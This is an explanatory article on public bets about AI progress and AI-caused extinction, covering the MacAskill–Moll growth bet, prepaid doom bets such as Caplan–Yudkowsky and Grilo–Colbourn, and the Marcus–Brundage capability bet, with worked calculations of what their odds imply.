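# Public bets on AI progress and AI catastrophe: odds, terms and results

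## How to read the odds in a bet: the 2026 wager on explosive growth

A public bet is a wager between named people on a stated outcome, with terms that anyone can read. Since 2017, economists, AI researchers and commentators have made a number of public bets about artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, others how fast AI will make economies grow, and a few whether it will wipe out humanity. Each bet has stakes, which are what the loser pays, and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that decide who has won. The odds are a record of what the bettors believe, as outsiders often assume, but only within limits that take some arithmetic to find.

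### The case for and against betting in public

The best-known slogan in favour of betting is the title of the economist Alex Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). The forecaster Nate Silver, whose model then put the odds of Barack Obama's re-election at between 3 and 4 to 1, had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the New York Times disapproved. Tabarrok replied that betting costs people who talk loosely more than it costs people who know the subject, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. At the model's odds, Silver should have been willing to take either side of the bet, so a coin toss could have decided which side he took.

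Bryan Caplan, an economist who has made public bets for about two decades, turned the idea into a personal rule. Under his "Bettor's Oath", he must bet on his words when challenged, or else refine or withdraw them, and he must not shame a loser. He explains in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets* that the aim is to separate people who state their views clearly from people who speak vaguely and then claim events proved them right.

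Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, disagrees, and has lost money to Caplan. Cowen bet that US unemployment would not fall below 5% before September 2033. As Caplan recorded at Econlib (2016), Cowen would pay him $10 if it did and collect $1 if it did not, and the rate reached 4.9% in January 2016. Cowen paid and admitted a mistake, but complained in *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (Marginal Revolution, 2016) that betting "tends to lock people into positions", makes them root for an outcome and turns the result into a status contest. He thought the bet had drawn attention away from other measures of the labour market, which still looked weak.

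Caplan answered at Econlib that a bet locks people in only by making them state their position, and that a loser has good reason to trust the losing theory less. That is a fair defence of clarity, but it is a weaker answer to Cowen's complaint about the labour market, where a single number had passed a threshold and the harder question of why the recovery was so uneven remained. Caplan concedes part of this in Econlib's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, where he writes that isolated bets prove nothing and treats a long record of winning as the stronger evidence.

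Cowen feared that a norm of betting would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied, in Econlib's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that it taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under criticism. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, mostly sides with Tabarrok and thinks that a refusal to bet is informative. But he suspects that the norm would also push people towards conventional opinions, because nobody asks them to bet on those.

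### What 4-to-1 odds imply

In August 2026 two groups agreed, on the social network X, to bet on whether AI will soon make the US economy grow explosively. The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per capita, which is output per person adjusted for inflation, rises to at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out three separate bets at the same odds. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll, while the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In total, the fast-growth side staked $60,000 and the other side staked $240,000.

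Take MacAskill's bet, and call the probability he gives to fast growth *p*. He gains $40,000 with probability *p* and loses $10,000 otherwise, so on average he can expect

40,000*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 50,000*p* − 10,000 dollars.

This is zero when *p* is 0.2. Twenty percent is MacAskill's break-even probability, the chance of winning at which the bet is worth exactly nothing to him: his own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Moll's expected gain is the same expression with the sign reversed, 10,000 − 50,000*p*, and it is positive only when *p* is below 0.2. (Counted as Moll's own chance of winning, the break-even probability is 80%.)

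If money is all that matters to them, MacAskill thinks fast growth is at least 20% likely and Moll thinks it is at most 20% likely. The terms call 20% the "implied probability" of fast growth, which is standard betting language, but neither man needs to believe that figure. MacAskill would expect to gain $500 if he put the chance at 21% and $15,000 if he put it at 50%, so he would have reason to sign in either case. With these odds, the two men's estimates could be nearly equal or nearly 100 percentage points apart.

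Moll's published views suggest that his estimate is well below his ceiling of one in five. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, September 2026) calls growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep exploding but doubt that output will follow. That would require all of these conditions to hold together: automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, people keep spending on what it produces, firms invest, AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy too much value, and AI automates research itself. Someone who finds 10% growth extremely unlikely can't consistently put the chance of 15% growth, on a shorter deadline, near one in five. If Moll put it at 2%, a number chosen only for illustration, his side of the bet would be worth $9,000 to him.

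The essay cites the bet as money behind its argument, but the bet tests only part of that argument. If growth per person ran at 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, Moll and Imas would have been badly wrong about the economy, but Moll would still collect $10,000. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how high the bet's growth threshold is. It models three paths for the US economy to 2030, and total growth reaches 15% a year only in the "extreme" one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

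MacAskill's stake is good evidence that he takes explosive growth by 2033 seriously, but no evidence that he expects it. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that neither side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

The bet is open as of December 2026 and may have grown. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), a second-hand report from November, gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. The odds would still be 4 to 1 and the break-even probability 20%.

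### The clauses and the disputes they prevent

Most of the document deals with ways the two sides could later disagree about who won. It names one data series, the quarterly figure for real GDP per capita from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so that neither side can later choose a more favorable measure.

The agreed rule compares output per person in each quarter with the highest level reached up to one year before, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count as explosive growth by itself. Suppose output per person stands at 100, falls to 80 in a slump and recovers to 95 a year later. It has grown almost 19% in twelve months, but the country is still poorer than before the slump. The fast-growth side needs a quarter at 115 or more. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders used a similar rule in an earlier bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, on whether world output would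 exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043.

Another clause defines "per capita" as per human. Without it, if official statistics counted AI systems as part of the population, output per head could fall sharply during a boom, and Moll and Ho would win on a technicality.

The parties also planned for revisions to the official statistics. The fast-growth side wins as soon as a BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. If the release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the BEA's third estimate, and later revisions do not reopen the bet. If the BEA drops the series, a neutral arbiter decides, but the parties have not yet chosen one. An earlier bet ran into a similar problem. Caplan bet the economist John Quiggin $100 that unemployment in 15 European countries would average at least 1.5 percentage points more than in the United States over 2009–18. Caplan writes in Bet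 On It's *I Win My European Unemployment Bet* that the 15-country average was hard to get by the end, so he had to use a 19-country figure, which was 10.3% against 6.8% for the United States. Quiggin still conceded. The 3.5-point gap left little to dispute, but a closer result could have led to a quarrel.

Payments rise with consumer prices from August 2026. Without that clause, inflation would have favoured the fast-growth side, which collects as soon as it wins, while Moll and Ho must wait until early 2034. At 3% inflation, a debt of $10,000 in 2026 money comes to about $12,400 by the end of 2033. Nobody pays before settlement, so interest rates matter much less than in a prepaid bet, where one party pays at the start. But this also means nobody holds the stakes in escrow, so the parties rely on one another's honour and reputation.

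### Why odds and beliefs come apart

The 20% line assumes that each bettor cares only about the dollars in this one bet. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2013) gives an example where this assumption fails. Smith had bet the economist Brad DeLong, at 50 to 1, that US inflation would go over 5% by July 2015. That bet alone would suggest he put the chance above 2%. But Smith had also taken the other side with Patrick Chovanec, giving odds of 25 to 1. If inflation stayed low, he would lose one pizza dinner to DeLong and win one from Chovanec. If it rose above 5%, he would win fifty and owe twenty-five. He could not lose overall whatever inflation did, so neither bet revealed his view of inflation.

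Tabarrok answered in *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that such cases are rare, because most personal bets concern something that nobody else is trading. That seems right for an exact match like Smith's, but partial hedges are easier to find. For example, someone with savings in AI companies could bet against explosive growth as a kind of insurance.

Even without a hedge, several factors move the break-even line. The table shows their effects for MacAskill and Moll. The assumptions are invented to show the direction and rough size of each effect, and don't describe either man's finances.

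| What enters the calculation | Assumption | MacAskill's floor | Moll's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money alone | Stakes of $10,000 and $40,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Risk aversion | Each owns $200,000 and judges gains and losses by the proportion they add or remove (logarithmic utility) | 22% | 18% |
| Counterparty risk | One chance in five that the loser does not pay | 24% | 17% |
| Money worth less in a boom | A dollar has half its usual value if fast growth comes | 33% | 33% |
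| Reputation | The publicity is worth $5,000 to each man, win or lose | 10% | 30% |

Risk aversion and counterparty risk, the chance that the loser cannot or will not pay, both make bettors demand better odds, so a signed bet implies a wider disagreement than its odds show. The prospect of a reputational gain has the opposite effect and can make that inference invalid. On the table's figures, MacAskill could sign while believing 12% and Moll while believing 28%, in which case the person betting on explosive growth would think it less likely than the person betting against it. Cowen made a similar point in 2013, in the Marginal Revolution exchange with Tabarrok, when he argued that the reward for winning a small bet is mainly pride and that such bets resemble loyalty to a sports team more than they reveal beliefs. Ho's $200,000 is harder to dismiss on those grounds, though how much losing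 it would hurt depends on Ho's wealth.

Bets about transformed economies have a particular problem, which is that money may be worth less to the bettors in a boom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that people who expect to be very rich soon, or dead, have little reason to save. By the same reasoning, they have little reason to want a payout that arrives only once they are rich. This raises the break-even probability for both men, since in a boom MacAskill would hardly need the $40,000 and Moll would hardly miss it. On this bet's terms alone, the effect should be modest. One year of 15% growth makes the average American 15% richer, and if a dollar loses value in proportion, the break-even probability rises from 20% to about 22%. Only a lasting boom, or a bettor with a lot of AI stock, would bring it close to 33%.

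MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to human survival, so their value to him depends on how much good a donation does in a fast-growth world. He has argued that large donors should hold most of their money until an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, partly because the money could then buy AI labour that fully replaces human work. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects that donors with shares in AI companies will be far richer by then, so any given sum will be tiny by comparison. If MacAskill thinks a donated dollar will do twice as much good in that world, his floor falls to 11%. If he accepted the objection and thought it would do half as much, the floor would be 33%.

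### A looser bet on the same question

Caplan has his own bet on AI and growth with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* says that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Karnofsky breaks even on average if his probability of winning is 1,000 divided by 6,000, or about 17%.

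That floor applies to the two outcomes combined. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but has not decided whether for better or worse, and the odds would be the same if he put the whole 17% on catastrophe. The stakes also lapse if either man dies before the bet resolves, so Karnofsky would neither win nor lose money in a disaster that killed them both. Strictly, then, the 17% is a floor on the probability he assigns to the two outcomes if both men live to settle the bet.

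Quadrupling world output in twenty years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, or a doubling every decade. Growth of 8% a year for two decades would therefore win the bet for Karnofsky without any single year coming near the 15% MacAskill needs. MacAskill could win with one year of very fast growth in an otherwise ordinary period, even if world output ended at only about twice its 2024 level.

The bets differ most in who decides the outcome. Moll and MacAskill agreed to use an official statistic, and other bettors have used a panel, but Karnofsky left the decision to Caplan, his opponent. Caplan is to judge what output was "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and has promised to count production that statisticians might miss, such as autonomous AI systems building things in outer space for their own purposes. The wording favors Karnofsky, who wins if Caplan finds it even plausible that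 output crossed either line. Relying on Caplan's judgment also makes the odds harder to read. If Karnofsky feared that Caplan would reject one valid claim in five, leaving him to pay the $1,000, he would need to think he had about a 21% chance of being right, rather than 17%, for the bet to be worth taking.

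## Bets that AI will end the world

Karnofsky and Caplan agreed to drop their stakes if either man dies before their bet resolves. A bet on human extinction can't use that rule, because the bet is about whether everyone dies, and a pessimist who is right can't collect afterwards. The bet can be prepaid instead. The optimist, who expects humanity to survive, pays the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can use the money until the settlement date, and repays a larger sum only if people are still alive then.

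### Caplan against Yudkowsky, 2017

In January 2017 Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that a sufficiently powerful system will kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for consumer price inflation, unless nonaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Nonaligned AI here means powerful AI that is not under human control and pursues ends of little human value. Yudkowsky drafted the terms, and Caplan published them at Econlib.

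Most of the clauses favour Caplan. If any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", the world has not ended and Yudkowsky must pay. Caplan would therefore win even if an AI disaster killed 99% of humanity. Survivors who lived only underground or as computer uploads would not be enough for him to win. For Yudkowsky to win, the AI must also be diverting most of the resources that humanity could one day have used in space. He says this loss is what he cares about, and an agreed third party must give it the most weight if the outcome is ambiguous.

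Caplan also wins if a person in control of an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world in the specific way that person wanted, but not if somebody builds an AGI and turns it loose, which Yudkowsky says he would not find surprising. The distinction doesn't affect the money, since Caplan could not collect in either case, but it ties the bet to the kind of disaster Yudkowsky predicts. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

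Under the terms, Yudkowsky also can't refuse to pay by claiming that the world is a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving everyone, if humanity appears to be alive and nobody definitely knows of anything like an AGI. If Caplan dies, the money is owed to his heirs, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if they inherit more than $200 from him.

Yudkowsky insisted that the announcement state that he strongly prefers that the world survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to bring that about. In a comment under the post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets, so Yudkowsky asked for one that he himself wanted to lose. He wrote that it did "not necessarily represent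 a strong epistemic stance", but allowed that readers might infer something from his choice of 2030, since survival until then had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

### What the odds imply, and why a loan would do as well

Each man risks $100, because half of the $200 repayment is Caplan's own money. The odds are therefore even rather than 2 to 1, and the break-even probability is 50%, ignoring interest.

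Thirteen years of interest changes that. Let *r* be the real interest rate, *T* the number of years and *p* the chance of doom. A debt of $200 due in *T* years costs 200/(1 + *r*)^*T* in today's money, because that smaller sum, if invested now, would grow to $200. Yudkowsky has to pay only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − *p*. If his alternative is no deal at all, he gains on average when the expected cost is below the $100 he receives:

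(1 − *p*) × 200/(1 + *r*)^*T* < 100, which is the same as *p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / 2.

The table gives this threshold for Caplan's 2017 bet and for a later bet on the same terms that runs for only 3.7 years.

| Real interest rate | Threshold over 13 years | Threshold over 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 39% |
| 20% | any chance of doom will do | 2% |

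At a real interest rate of 5.5%, the threshold disappears because Caplan could double his $100 in 13 years without Yudkowsky. He therefore calls the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than the end of the world.

Suppose Caplan would otherwise have put the $100 in a bond until 2030. Both the bond and Yudkowsky's promise would be worthless to him if the world ended. If the world survives, the promise pays 5.5% a year and the bond pays the market rate. Caplan should therefore prefer the bet whenever the market rate is below 5.5% and he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, however likely he thinks doom is. His estimate of that chance matters only if he would otherwise have spent the money at once.

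The same reasoning applies to the pessimist. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will repay a mortgage after the world ends. If Yudkowsky borrows $100 from a bank at a real interest rate *i*, he owes $100(1 + *i*)^13 in 2030, and his expected repayment is that sum multiplied by 1 − *p*. His expected repayment to Caplan is $200 multiplied by the same factor. The factor cancels, so however likely he thinks doom is, the bet is cheaper than the loan only if the bank charges more than 5.5% above inflation.

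So preferring the bet to a loan is not evidence of how likely the bettor thinks doom is. The 35% threshold applies only to someone who can't or won't borrow on similar terms. Sumner accepted that the exchange made sense as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record. Another reader objected that the sums were trivial compared with either man's income over 13 years.

In the same comments, a reader described their own older bet with Yudkowsky, to which the loan objection does not apply. The reader paid him $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Unlike an ordinary loan, which must be repaid as long as the world survives, this debt is due only if such an AI is created and people survive it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that combination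 below 1%. The bet is therefore more informative about his beliefs than the one he made with Caplan, although an estimate below 1% could mean either that he thought such an AI would almost certainly be fatal or that he doubted anyone would build one.

### Greg Colbourn's bets

Vasco Grilo made the next large prepaid bet to raise money for animals. He had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he looked for someone very worried about AI and found Greg Colbourn. Colbourn is an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI.

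Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024. The money goes to Grilo or to an organisation he chooses, at present the animal charity The Humane League. If Grilo has died, it goes to the last organisation he named.

Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. In the discussion of the bet, he gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million per year, which comes to roughly one in 2.7 million over the life of the bet.

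The bet lasts about 3.7 years, and doubling money in that time takes a real return of about 21% a year. At 2% real interest, Colbourn can expect to gain if the chance of catastrophe is above 46%. His own estimate is 50%, which gives his €20,000 debt an expected cost of about €9,300 in 2024 money, roughly €700 less than the €10,000 he received.

Colbourn had three main reasons for betting, all largely unrelated to that margin. He told Grilo's readers that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028, because it might help prevent the disaster. Anyone who believes that should take the deal at any probability of doom, even zero, since each euro received does more good than the two repaid. The belief isn't independent of his forecast, though, because it would be hard to hold without thinking the danger near. He also expected his investments to more than double if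 the world survived, which alone would cover the repayment. Finally, he wanted to show that he was serious, and he would count it as a win if the publicity persuaded even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did.

Several readers thought Colbourn had made a bad bargain. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that he could borrow 10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about 15,000 four years later, or donate the money himself. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose the collateral. Even at a steady 15%, a debt of €10,000 would grow to only about €16,700 by January 2028, while the bet costs €20,000 plus inflation. Limited credit therefore explains only part of his choice, and the rest must be due to the publicity. He usually offered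 to double the money over five years, or about 15% a year, but he shortened the term for Grilo to get a first bet of this kind agreed.

Another commenter disliked the bet because of the publicity. The commenter argued that other bets become harder to interpret when people accept a financial loss to promote a cause but present the bet as a statement of belief. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

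### Securing the repayment

Grilo's more practical worry was whether Colbourn would pay. Global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022, and at that rate €10,000 left in his own fund would have grown to about €12,000. For the bet to be worthwhile, he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised repayment. He expected 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn's character and finances.

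The more strongly a pessimist believes that AI will end the world, the less reason they have to save money for afterwards. One commenter pointed out that someone who expects the world to end within four years could rationally spend everything on preventing it and worry about the debt only if the world survived. Colbourn replied that this willingness to sacrifice shared trust for short-term gain had created the danger from AI. Grilo expected the risk to look much the same in 2028 as in 2024, and so expected Colbourn to feel no new pressure to default.

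Guaranteeing that the optimist will be repaid can also defeat the purpose of the bet. For example, a pessimist with $30,000 in savings who accepts $10,000 now and puts the $20,000 repayment in a locked account has $20,000 to spend before the end, compared with $30,000 if they had refused the bet. Prepayment helps a pessimist only if the repayment is unsecured, or secured with something hard to turn into cash, such as a house. One potential bettor asked for a house as security, but Colbourn had heard that a court would not enforce such a contract. Another commenter thought that a debt secured on a house would be a mortgage and might break the rules on mortgage lending. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 in total, but found it difficult to guarantee his payment.

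A later agreement was written as a conditional gift instead of a wager to try to make it easier to enforce. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) describes giving $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for Colbourn's promise to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on its date, so a catastrophe could cancel the payments without killing everyone. Ignoring interest, Colbourn would break even if the chance of such a catastrophe before July 2026 were one third. If there were no chance of one before then, he would need a 57% chance of one before January 2028 to break even.

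By 2024 Colbourn had tried and failed to interest Caplan in a bet. On 21 April 2026 Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he had paid Colbourn $250. Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, on the same terms that Yudkowsky accepted. Caplan is pleased to be doubling his money in under four years this time, a real return of about 21% a year if Colbourn pays. The threshold for Colbourn is again about 46%, against 35% for Yudkowsky at the same interest rate. Caplan adds that pessimists should like the deal better as well, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

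All of these agreements are still open in December 2026. Grilo's will be the first extinction bet to settle, at the end of 2027.

### Should worried people bet or borrow?

Caplan ended his announcement by saying that he had never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing massively to enjoy the world's last few years. He thought anyone who took the pessimistic view seriously would obviously do so.

Caplan's argument is strong against people who are nearly certain of doom but weak against the much larger group who think extinction is a serious possibility. Someone who borrows $100 at 8% real interest, due at the start of 2030, will owe about $133. If they think there is a 20% chance of doom before then, they expect to repay $106 on average, which makes the loan cheap but gives them no reason to mortgage a house for it. If they think the chance is 90%, they expect to repay $13 and should borrow a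 great deal, unless there is nothing they want to buy.

How people behave is a poor guide to whether they believe their own forecasts, even when those forecasts are extreme. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, retells the psychologist Paul Bloom's story of a computer scientist who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%, but avoided the question when Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement. The essay also notes that people with a fatal diagnosis change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs and some moderate effects on gifts and savings. If these patients mostly keep to their habits, then saving for retirement is weak evidence that a worried researcher is insincere. The essay adds that people trying to persuade officials about AI also have a social reason for restraint, because they lose credibility if they live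 as though the world were about to end.

Cowen distrusts small public bets as evidence of belief, and in August 2026 he asked people worried about AI to take a financial position instead. The science writer Tom Chivers had said that his median expectation was an enormous economic boost from AI, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone. Betting against the stock market would therefore lose money if the boost came and be pointless if everyone died. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen answered that Chivers could keep his shares and also buy put options far "out of the money". These give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price far below today's, so they are cheap and pay only in a crash. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble in which the owner could cash in,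 and that people who still won't buy the options probably don't believe, deep down, that things will go so badly.

Some replied that there would be no such period, because AI systems would control all infrastructure before anyone became alarmed. Cowen found this absurd. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he asked why people who can already see the danger assume that nobody else will notice as the evidence accumulates. If the coming evidence would persuade no one, they need to explain their own confidence. He added that someone who buys the options with savings and then dies suddenly has not given up any spending.

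This is a good challenge to anyone who claims both to foresee the disaster and to know that it will surprise everybody else, but it assumes that alarming evidence about AI would push share prices down. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) says that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They think AI will become extremely powerful and that this carries some risk of extinction. The power matters more to an investor, and the opposing view is that AI is a bubble. News of a startling new capability could both frighten them and raise share prices. Yglesias thinks it is a little embarrassing for their side that its view is so hard to tell apart from optimism, but his argument answers Cowen's. Buying the options makes sense for someone who thinks a crash is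 likelier than the option prices imply, and a person can fear extinction without thinking that.

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, accepted that bets on doom itself don't work and proposed betting on protective policies. For example, a worried person would bet that the United States will halt data centre construction before 2030, or will sign a meaningful agreement on advanced AI with China. The opponent needs an opinion only about the politics, not about extinction. If the policy passes, the worried bettor wins money and the world is more likely to survive. If it fails, the bettor loses money that was likely to be less useful anyway.

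Suppose, for example, that a halt has a 20% chance of happening, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% with it and 45% without. A worried person who values money only if humanity survives could then pay up to 33 cents, rather than 20, for a contract that returns a dollar if the halt happens. Commenters objected that the stake is locked up when it could be funding campaigns, and that the bet gives the other side a reason to work against the policy. They also noted that money for reducing the danger might be worth most when a policy narrowly passes or narrowly fails, which makes it hard to know which side to take. Outsiders would also find the bid hard to interpret, because someone with no fear of AI would pay the same 33 cents if they thought a halt had a one-in-three chance.

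## The Marcus-Brundage bet on ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, has a bet on AI's abilities with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. The bet runs until the end of 2027. Both parties to such a bet can expect to be alive when it ends, so neither has to pay in advance. Deciding who has won is hard, because no official statistic measures whether a machine can follow a film or write a good novel. The bettors have to write their own tests and find people to mark them.

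### From Elon Musk to Miles Brundage

Marcus first proposed his tests for a bet with Elon Musk. In mid-2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis drew up five tasks, and an AI would have to manage at least three of them to count as AGI. The tasks were to follow films, answer questions about novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write long bug-free programs from a plain description, and turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that other experts then brought the pool to $500,000, but that Musk did not reply.

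Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and added in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, that the investor Damion Hankejh would raise the bet to $10 million. On 31 August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered to bet another $1 million. Two days later Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk had answered neither offer.

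Musk's silence is weak evidence about his beliefs. Wadhwa and Marcus called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, so accepting would have gained him little and risked some embarrassment.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, gives the terms of the bet Brundage accepted from Marcus. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking, because hardware progress is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The list keeps the other four tasks from 2022.

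| No. | Task | On the 2022 list? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Yes |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Yes |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious hallucinations (invented facts) | No |
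| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | No |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | No |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert or from a plain-language description, without just joining up existing libraries | Yes |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | No |
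| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | No |
| 9 | Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", with little or no human involvement | No |
| 10 | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Yes |

The bettors describe four of these tasks as ones ordinary adults might be expected to do, two as work for experts and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They clarified task 3 by adding the New York Times standard for obituaries, which probably makes it too hard for an ordinary adult.

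### The odds and the pledge

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000) to break even, if a dollar given to the winner's charity counts as a dollar won.

The bet favors Marcus at any probability below that. Even if he thought AI had an 80% chance of passing, his expected gain would be $2,400. Marcus and Brundage later added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Marcus has stated those beliefs elsewhere. For example, he forecast in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

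The odds are also a poor guide to Brundage's beliefs, because both men have pledged to donate their full sums whoever wins. Brundage will give $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the result decides only who picks the charities.

Suppose each man would have given the same amount to his own favourite charity without the bet. Brundage is then risking the choice of where $20,000 goes to gain the choice of where $2,000 goes, so the odds are still ten to one. But if he loses, he loses only the extra good he thinks the money would have done at his own charity. If he thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, he is risking the equivalent of $4,000 to win $400. His break-even probability is still 91%, but other motives matter more because the stakes are smaller. If the publicity were worth $1,000 to him, he would break even at 68%. The same publicity would lower the figure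 only to 86% for someone risking $20,000 of his own money to win $2,000 for himself.

Brundage's own forecasts are therefore better evidence of his confidence than the stakes are. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his 2025 prediction of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", which he called a very rough estimate. He wasn't discussing the bet, and an AI could be superhuman in most respects and still write mediocre novels. He also expected that during 2025 AI would develop capabilities dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident, a forecast Taylor graded as likely false.

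### How the judges are to decide

A panel of judges will settle the bet. Marcus and Brundage must agree on its members, and the published terms name none. Marcus said in the comments under his and Brundage's post that he is not a judge. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone and may take months to decide, so the result could come well into 2028.

The judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible by the deadline at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. Nobody has to be selling a product that does the task, so Brundage won't lose one merely because no company saw any profit in it. For an obituary or a legal brief, the judges could have somebody build the system and try it. It is much harder to see how they could find a Pulitzer-caliber book feasible if no AI had written one, so the rule will probably help Brundage least on the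 hardest tasks.

Ten completely separate systems would not count. The terms allow some tailoring, on the grounds that people don't write great screenplays without first seeing films, but they don't allow a system built entirely for one task. This rule is meant to ensure that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence, as both men agreed it would be.

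One reader complained that the terms do not cover repeatability, since a single brief without invented cases might be a fluke. The word "reliably" appears in the tasks on novels and code but not in the one on legal briefs. The judges will have to decide how many attempts to require.

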